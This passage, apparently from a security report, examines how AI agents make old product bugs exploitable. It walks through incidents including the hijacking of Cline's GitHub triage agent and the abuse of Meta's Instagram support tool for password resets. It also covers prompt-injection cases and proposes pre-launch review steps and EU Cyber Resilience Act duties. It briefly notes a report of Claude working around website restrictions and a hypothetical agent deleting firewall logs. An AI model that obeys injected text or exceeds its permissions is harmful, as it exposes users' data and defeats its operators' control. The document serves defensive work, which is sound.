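In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent for software developers, set up an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run commands while analysing it. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent could only read the project's code and write on the reports. But it shared temporary storage with the automatic job that released new versions each night, which held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. An outsider who controlled the agent could use the storage to take over the release job.

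The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within thirty minutes, but deleted the wrong credential and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, somebody used that credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed another program, OpenClaw. This version was available for about eight hours. Cline said it had found no evidence of exposed user data and that OpenClaw wasn't malicious, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

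The newsletter article *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the break-in to a report submitted on 27 January, before Khan published. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the intruder stole the credential.

If the usual account is right, the agent made an existing weakness easier to exploit. Sharing storage between jobs is a standard GitHub feature, and it was much less risky before the agent gave outsiders a way to run commands in one of those jobs. The agent didn't make the result worse, because anyone who took over the release job by another route could have published the same software.

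#### Instagram

The other attack affected many more people, but it's less clear how much the AI contributed. Meta had an AI support tool that helped people locked out of their Instagram accounts and could send them a password reset link. In a notice to US state authorities, Meta said that on 31 May it discovered outsiders using the tool to reset other people's passwords. It said the tool had worked as intended, but that because of a bug, separate code had not checked whether the email address a person gave belonged to the account.

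Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for the trick had spread on Telegram and that intruders had briefly defaced the Obama White House account. The campaign lasted nearly seven weeks, according to The Decoder. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected. The Decoder treats this number as a minimum, but Meta called it an "upper bound" because some of the resets may have been legitimate (Roth, 2026, *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*).

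These accounts don't show whether the faulty code was older than the AI tool. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would have been just as easy to abuse. According to Meta, nobody had to trick the model, because it was meant to send reset links.

#### Other evidence

Attackers use prompt injection outside laboratories. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that the security research group Unit 42 documented 22 techniques in March 2026 and warned that the damage depends on the affected system's privileges. This supports the claim that agents can make the damage worse, but the report isn't about old bugs.

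CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited includes several in AI software. In March, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a framework for building agents, that attackers had exploited within 20 hours of its disclosure (SC Media, *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*). In September, it added a flaw in LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026). These flaws were in the AI software itself, so they aren't evidence that agents expose bugs in older products.

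As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed attack in which an agent made a demonstrably older bug in an established product exploitable.

### Attackers who use AI to find bugs

Old bugs may also become more dangerous because AI helps attackers find them, whether or not the product has an agent. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports the discovery of a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an attacker's agent allegedly logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data. CISA has responded to the spread of AI-driven attacks with new defensive guidance, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). If an attack would still work with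 the product's own agent removed, that agent isn't the cause.

Agents can also misuse a weakness when no attacker is present. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites.

### Who reports these cases

Varonis, AppOmni, Noma and Koi all sell security products, and an alarming demonstration is good advertising. The flaws they reported were real, since the affected vendors fixed them, but this incentive influences which cases become public. Nobody publishes an article when a company adds an agent and all its old bugs remain harmless. The public cases therefore show how an agent can expose a weakness, but provide almost no evidence of how often this happens. TicketOracle is more informative in one respect because it also reports failed attacks, but the researchers built the flaw themselves.

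The people who find a flaw may also describe it more dramatically than the official record does. AppOmni demonstrated a stranger becoming an administrator, while the CVE entry states only that an attacker could do whatever the impersonated user was allowed to do. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an administrator is allowed to create another administrator. TechInformed recommends the official wording as the safer starting point for companies assessing their exposure.

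Other omissions make the danger look smaller than it is. Successful attackers rarely disclose what they did, and a vendor can fix a bug on its own servers without telling anyone. ServiceNow's conversation logs didn't show whether somebody had impersonated a user, so the company's statement that it had no evidence of attacks is only modestly reassuring.

### Are these just old bugs?

Much of the evidence supports the view that these are ordinary bugs, which vendors should have fixed regardless of AI. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model "usually does not create the underlying vulnerability itself". They cite a shop's chatbot that gave out customers' contact details to anyone who supplied an order number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the code behind the chatbot didn't check who was asking. A search form connected to the same code would have leaked the same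 details. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) likewise attributes the Cline attack to a combination of well-understood weaknesses.

Singh and colleagues compared OWASP's ten main risks for language model applications with older web flaws. They linked all but misinformation to entries in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. But some of the links are loose. Several risks share the broad category of exposing sensitive information, and one of the entries for prompt injection describes prompt injection itself.

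The objection is less convincing as a criticism of the vendors' earlier decisions, since it is often sensible to postpone fixing a bug that nobody can exploit. In other cases, such as Bing's image search and the lookup feature in code editors, there was arguably no bug to fix.

When an attack needs both the bug and the agent, nobody can divide the danger into a share for each. But as with SearchLeak, fixing the bug may take very little away from users. TicketOracle's developers could have let the model choose only an event and used ordinary code to build the web address. That would have blocked these attacks with all seven models, and visitors could still have asked about concerts.

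## What a security review should require before an agent is added

Most repairs in the public cases were small. Salesforce took back one domain, Anthropic tightened one address check, and ServiceNow replaced one shared secret. Finding the weak point in advance was harder, because it was often in a part of the product that nobody had associated with the agent. The cases suggest ten requirements for a review before launch. Most also apply to a customer who connects another company's agent to a product.

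### Map what the agent reads and every way out

The review should start by listing everything the agent reads, who can write to each source, and every route by which data can leave or an action can take effect, because the later steps depend on this list.

Some sources look internal but contain text written by outsiders. In ForcedLeak, the agent read a record that a stranger had submitted to the company's database through a web form. The map also needs to include every path by which text can reach the agent and be treated as its user's request, such as ServiceNow's older chatbot interface.

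Design documents are likely to miss some of the ways data can leave the product. A team can find more of them by running the agent in a test copy of the product and recording every network request made by the browser and the vendor's servers. In SearchLeak, the request that reached the attacker came from Bing's server, so the browser's traffic would have shown only a request to Bing.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, recommends security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. A team can't place those controls without knowing where the entry and exit points are.

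### Reopen flaws closed as low-impact

With the map, the team can check whether the reason for closing each old bug report still holds. The team should include reports closed as intended behaviour, since Google at first gave that answer about its API keys. If the vendor has published VEX statements, they already record some of these reasons.

For each report, the team should ask which of the four preconditions was missing and whether the agent supplies it. The team should count a precondition as supplied if a hijacked agent could supply it, even if the current model usually refuses. A vendor may switch models later, and in the TicketOracle tests, stricter instructions didn't stop Llama from obeying a planted review.

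#### An invented example: 400 closed reports

Suppose a company sells help-desk software and has 400 closed reports of low-severity flaws. It plans to add an agent that reads customers' tickets, looks up their records with the support worker's permissions, and drafts replies.

The team first sets aside 28 duplicates and 62 reports about code it has since replaced, which leaves 310. It checks that the replaced code is really gone, because in ShadowPrompt an old version of the CAPTCHA was still online. It then sorts the rest by what was missing when the report was closed:

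| What was missing | Reports | Reports where the agent might supply everything missing |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's input couldn't reach the flaw | 96 | 14 |
| The input couldn't steer what happened | 58 | 5 |
| The affected component held no useful authority | 44 | 11 |
| The result couldn't get out or take effect | 41 | 9 |
| Two or more of these | 54 | 4 |
| The notes don't say | 17 | 17 |
| **Total** | **310** | **60** |

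One of the 60 reports is about an export function that ignores its record limit. The team had closed it because only supervisors could use the function, and they could see all the records anyway. The team reopens it because the agent will have this function as a tool and reads text from strangers. A report about a crash in the mobile app stays closed because the agent doesn't connect to that app.

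If sorting takes ten minutes per report and re-examination takes three hours, the work will take about 247 hours, or 33 working days. Two engineers could finish it in less than four weeks. For each of the 60 reports they re-examine, they can fix the bug, change the agent so that a precondition is still missing (for example, by removing the export tool), or leave the report closed with a new written reason.

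Quick sorting will produce some mistakes, so the team should also recheck a random sample of the other 250. If it checks 25 and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that at most about one in ten of the 250 was sorted wrongly. If it checks 50 and finds no errors, that limit falls to about one in twenty.

A more serious limit of reopening old reports is that it finds only flaws somebody reported, so the review also has to examine parts of the product that have no bug reports.

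### List trusted addresses

For every address the product trusts, the team should ask:

- Does the company or its partner still own it? The one in ForcedLeak had expired.
- Does any service there fetch or forward an address that a user supplies? Bing and Teams both did.
- Can anyone else run code or publish content there? In ShadowPrompt, the trusted subdomain hosted another company's CAPTCHA.
- Does the agent use the list for something its authors didn't have in mind? VS Code's list of trusted links also came to control which pages the agent could fetch.

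A program can check ownership every day, but somebody who knows the services has to answer the other questions. Where possible, each entry on the list should name a single service instead of a whole website, so that trusting Bing's pictures doesn't also mean trusting Bing's image search.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that outdated or incomplete allowlists can give an agent access to resources or commands beyond its intended privileges. The warning is about what the agent may use, so a team that follows it should also check the browser's allowlist.

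### List old credentials and account links

An old password, key or shared secret may give access to more than it originally did. For each one, the team should record where copies exist, which services accept it now, and which others would accept it once the agent is running. After the problem with Google's keys, Truffle Security advised customers to check every project for the Gemini service, look for keys that could use it, and search their code for exposed copies.

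The attack on Cline showed that credentials near the agent matter too. The six agencies recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when a job ends, which would limit how long a thief could use a stolen one.

The team should also list every link through which another program can identify a user to the product. BodySnatcher exploited such links. AppOmni warns that changing a link's settings in ServiceNow is not enough to require a second proof of identity, because a separate script has to carry out the check. The team should therefore try to log in without the second proof and confirm that the attempt fails.

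Protecting the normal login page is not enough. Costello points out that an attacker who controlled the agent could have told it to enable another login method or create an interface that required no login.

### Find features that react to what the agent does

Marzouk's "Secure for AI" principle applies to more than code editors. Other products also have features that react automatically, such as a rule that emails a customer when a ticket closes or a workflow that starts when somebody adds a record.

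Starting from the agent is probably easier than listing every feature. The team can have the agent perform each kind of write action in a test copy of the product and watch how the rest of the product responds. The test copy should include the add-ons that customers commonly install, since these can react in ways the vendor doesn't know about.

When the team finds a reaction, it may be able to retain the feature by requiring approval when the agent caused the change, or by keeping the agent away from the files and records that trigger the reaction, as Cursor now does with configuration files.

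### Make output safe before display

Microsoft's safeguard in SearchLeak ran after the browser had requested the picture. The product should make each piece of an answer safe before displaying it, and the team should test unfinished answers as well as complete ones. The same applies to previews, which didn't prevent leaks in Marzouk's tests.

A simpler option is to load nothing from the network when displaying an answer. Users would lose external images, which may matter little in an email summary. Displaying an answer would then be closer to a harmless action, which is how the rules for a control such as ChainCaps may treat it.

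### Check the user's permission at the resource

When an agent requests a record, the system that holds the record should check whether the person behind the request is allowed to see it. This prevents the original confused deputy problem.

A security review should require a new permission check for each request an agent makes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that gets broad access when it starts and then relies on stored permission decisions. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can use account functions that should have required a new check for each request, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

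Delay is not a good reason to skip the permission check. In Dantuluri and Sundi's test system, each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, while a model takes at least a few tenths of a second to respond. The system rejected all 200,000 forged permissions the researchers tried. As they had expected, a stolen permission worked if the thief could also pose as its owner. For the same reason, a permission check wouldn't have stopped BodySnatcher.

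The check also doesn't help against prompt injection when the user is entitled to the data. For that case, the agencies recommend requiring human approval before the agent sends data out over the network or takes an action where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting important records. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

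### Remove unused agents

BodySnatcher relied on an example agent that a customer might never have used. A vendor should therefore ship example agents switched off or leave them out.

Customers need to look for agents that people have stopped using. ServiceNow's management software flags any that have been inactive for more than 90 days, according to AppOmni. The six agencies recommend that organisations keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that aren't on it.

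### Provide logs and an off switch

A useful log records which tools the agent called, what it retrieved, whose permissions it used, and how that person proved their identity. The proof of identity would help investigators find impostors, which ServiceNow's conversation logs didn't do.

The agent must not be able to change the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine another case, in which an insider asks an agent that installs updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does so because its permissions allow it. They recommend storing logs where agents can't write, and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

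An off switch should stop running tasks and cancel the agent's credentials. Cline removed its agent quickly but left an exposed credential active. If an agent has passed work to other agents, cancelling its permission should cancel theirs as well. The team should test the switch before launch and check that it can undo the agent's recent changes.

### Repeat the review when something changes

A new tool, a new data source, wider permissions or a cheaper model can supply a precondition that was missing at the last review. The second review should be much quicker if the team kept its notes from the first.

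Suppose the help-desk company later lets its agent issue refunds. This gives the agent more authority, so the team only has to recheck the reports it left closed at least partly because authority was missing. These are the 33 reports where authority was the only missing precondition, and any of the 50 with several missing preconditions where authority was one of them. That is at most 83 reports, and many will take only a few minutes.

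*The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security testing company SCHUTZWERK, proposes a similar check before every software release. The team asks which interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies have changed, what new kinds of misuse these changes allow, and whether the existing risk assessment is still accurate.

### What official guidance asks for

The agencies' joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, comes closest to these requirements. It says an agent can significantly change the threats to an existing system, and advises organisations to identify those threats before deployment. It also says examining components separately is not enough, and recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangerous interactions between parts that may each be working properly.

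However, the guidance does not include a step for reopening flaws closed as low-impact. A team could follow it and still overlook an old report, unless somebody remembered the bug while discussing threats. The guidance does say that poor control of an agent's privileges can change the impact of a "buggy agent from minor to catastrophic", but this refers to bugs in the agent, not in the older product around it.

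It is also stricter than most vendors in recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out an assistant that searches a company's email, which is one of the main things vendors sell.

Other official work is less specific about old products. The agencies recommend using OWASP's work on AI risks and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to analyse threats. They also list OWASP's ten main risks for agentic applications and NIST's framework for managing AI risk as further reading. A team can use a general list of risks to think of questions, but not to identify which of its own old reports to reopen. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. This is a good reason to reassess the rest of the product,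 although the warning itself doesn't require it.

The CVE Program's rules come a little closer, but they don't require anybody to recheck old flaws either. Of the official texts, a European law can most plausibly be read as requiring some reassessment.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, including the duty to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. An old bug that an agent makes exploitable could therefore put a product in breach, even if the manufacturer previously had good reason not to fix it.

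#### When an agent is a "substantial modification"

The European Union defines a substantial modification as a change to a product already on the market that affects whether it meets the essential security requirements, or that alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. A change of any size can qualify. SCHUTZWERK notes that even a small convenience, such as keeping users logged in, can do so if it exposes new data or adds a new interface.

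Adding an agent could clearly qualify. The European Union's example is a new input element in an application, which gives attackers another place to attack and requires the manufacturer to check the input. An agent that reads email from strangers is a much larger change of this kind. If it can also act on what it reads, it may change the product's purpose too, for instance from displaying messages to answering them.

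Adding an agent won't always count as a substantial change. An agent that can only search the product's own help pages adds little risk. A manufacturer that had planned for the agent and covered it in the original risk assessment would also have a good argument that nothing substantial had changed.

The European Commission published guidance on these questions on 27 July 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy Thomas Murray, says the Commission may later publish guidance on how this law fits with the EU's AI Act. As of late July, the EU had not cited any technical standard that a manufacturer could follow to be presumed compliant, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Manufacturers will have to make many of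 these judgements themselves.

#### What would follow

The EU Cyber Resilience Act treats a substantially modified product as new, so its maker has to assess it again. But the maker needn't repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance. Whether a reassessment catches dormant bugs therefore depends on how well the maker judges what the agent affects. An engineer who sees that Bing's image search code hasn't changed might reasonably call it unaffected, even if adding an agent has made an old bug in it exploitable.

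For a product on the market before 11 December 2027, most of the duties apply only if the maker substantially modifies the product after that date, so adding an agent in 2026 doesn't trigger them. Orrick says that even a substantial modification after that date doesn't oblige the maker to bring the whole product into compliance. This is a significant gap because old programs are the most likely to have accumulated dormant bugs.

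The law covers software that customers install or run themselves, but usually not software that runs on the vendor's servers. On that reading, it would cover desktop Excel and VS Code, but probably not Copilot's search page or ServiceNow's hosted platform. However, a vendor's own online service counts as part of an installed product if the product needs it for one of its functions, so the law may cover the online part of Copilot that Excel relies on.

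Manufacturers must also keep their risk assessments accurate and up to date, whether or not a change is substantial. This is the closest the law comes to a general duty to reconsider old flaws, because it is hard to assess a product's risks accurately without considering what an agent can do with known bugs. But the law doesn't specifically require manufacturers to review closed bug reports.

Customers can ask for more than the law requires. Thomas Murray advises companies to reassess a supplier's product whenever it is substantially modified. A customer could specify in the contract that adding an agent triggers a reassessment, and ask which closed flaws the supplier has reconsidered.

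### What vendors say they now do

Google's changes go beyond the one flaw researchers reported. Besides rejecting unrestricted keys for Gemini, Google now requires developers to choose at least one restriction when they create a key in its cloud console, according to Truffle Security. That should help protect any service a project adds later, because a new key will no longer work with all of them automatically.

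ServiceNow offers customers a list of inactive agents and an approval process for new ones, but customers have to set up the approvals themselves. Its newer default of denying access to agents doesn't cover existing systems, so long-standing customers, who probably have the most old settings, may get the least protection.

In response to ForcedLeak, Salesforce added a check on the addresses its agents produce. Microsoft's notices about Copilot and Excel describe individual flaws, not how the company reviews a product before adding an agent. Microsoft's search for other uses of VS Code's list of trusted websites came closer to the kind of review needed.

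None of these measures publicly commits the companies to reopening low-severity reports when they add an agent to a product. Vendors rarely publish their triage procedures, so the companies may reopen such reports internally.

### Is the review worth the cost and delay?

The help-desk company's 33 working days are manageable, but a vendor with 40,000 closed reports would need about 3,300 days at the same rate, or roughly 15 years of one engineer's time. That vendor would have to start with the components the agent touches and search the reports for them automatically. A model could help sort the reports, provided that people checked a sample of its decisions.

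There is also little evidence of how many exploitable bugs such a search would find. If a team has only a few days, it should probably start with its lists of trusted addresses and old credentials. These lists are usually much shorter than the bug backlog, and reviewing them would have exposed weaknesses involved in SearchLeak, EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, BodySnatcher and the Google keys case.

A vendor can launch an agent with limited access before finishing the whole review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent little access at first and adding more in stages. The help-desk company could begin with an agent that reads only the company's manuals. It could then add customers' tickets after re-examining the 14 reports of bugs that lacked only outsiders' input to be exploitable, along with any other reports that tickets might affect.

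For products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers can use cost only to a limited extent to justify leaving a risk in place. According to Orrick, they must judge the remaining risk by whether the product is secure enough, not by their commercial strategy or how much risk they are willing to accept.

### Would it be better just to limit the agent?

Some security researchers would put the effort into restricting the agent rather than reopening bug reports. Dantuluri and Sundi argue that a system is well governed only if an agent under an attacker's complete control still can't exceed the authority it was given. Reopening reports helps only with known bugs, but this restriction also works against bugs nobody has found, as the later Bash patch did.

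This is a good reason to limit the agent first. Each permission withheld also shortens the review, because the agent then creates fewer of the conditions needed to exploit old bugs. For example, if the help-desk agent has no export tool, the team can leave the bug report about the export limit closed.

But someone still has to decide which limits are enough. Tran-Truong and colleagues found that one extra destination can undo most of the protection, so whoever sets such a limit needs to know what each destination does with the data it receives. The map and the list of trusted addresses provide that information.

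The limits on an agent also often depend on older parts of the product, such as VS Code's list of trusted websites. A vendor that relies on an old safeguard to contain a new agent should at least reopen the bug reports about that safeguard, including those it closed because bypassing the safeguard gained an attacker nothing at the time.
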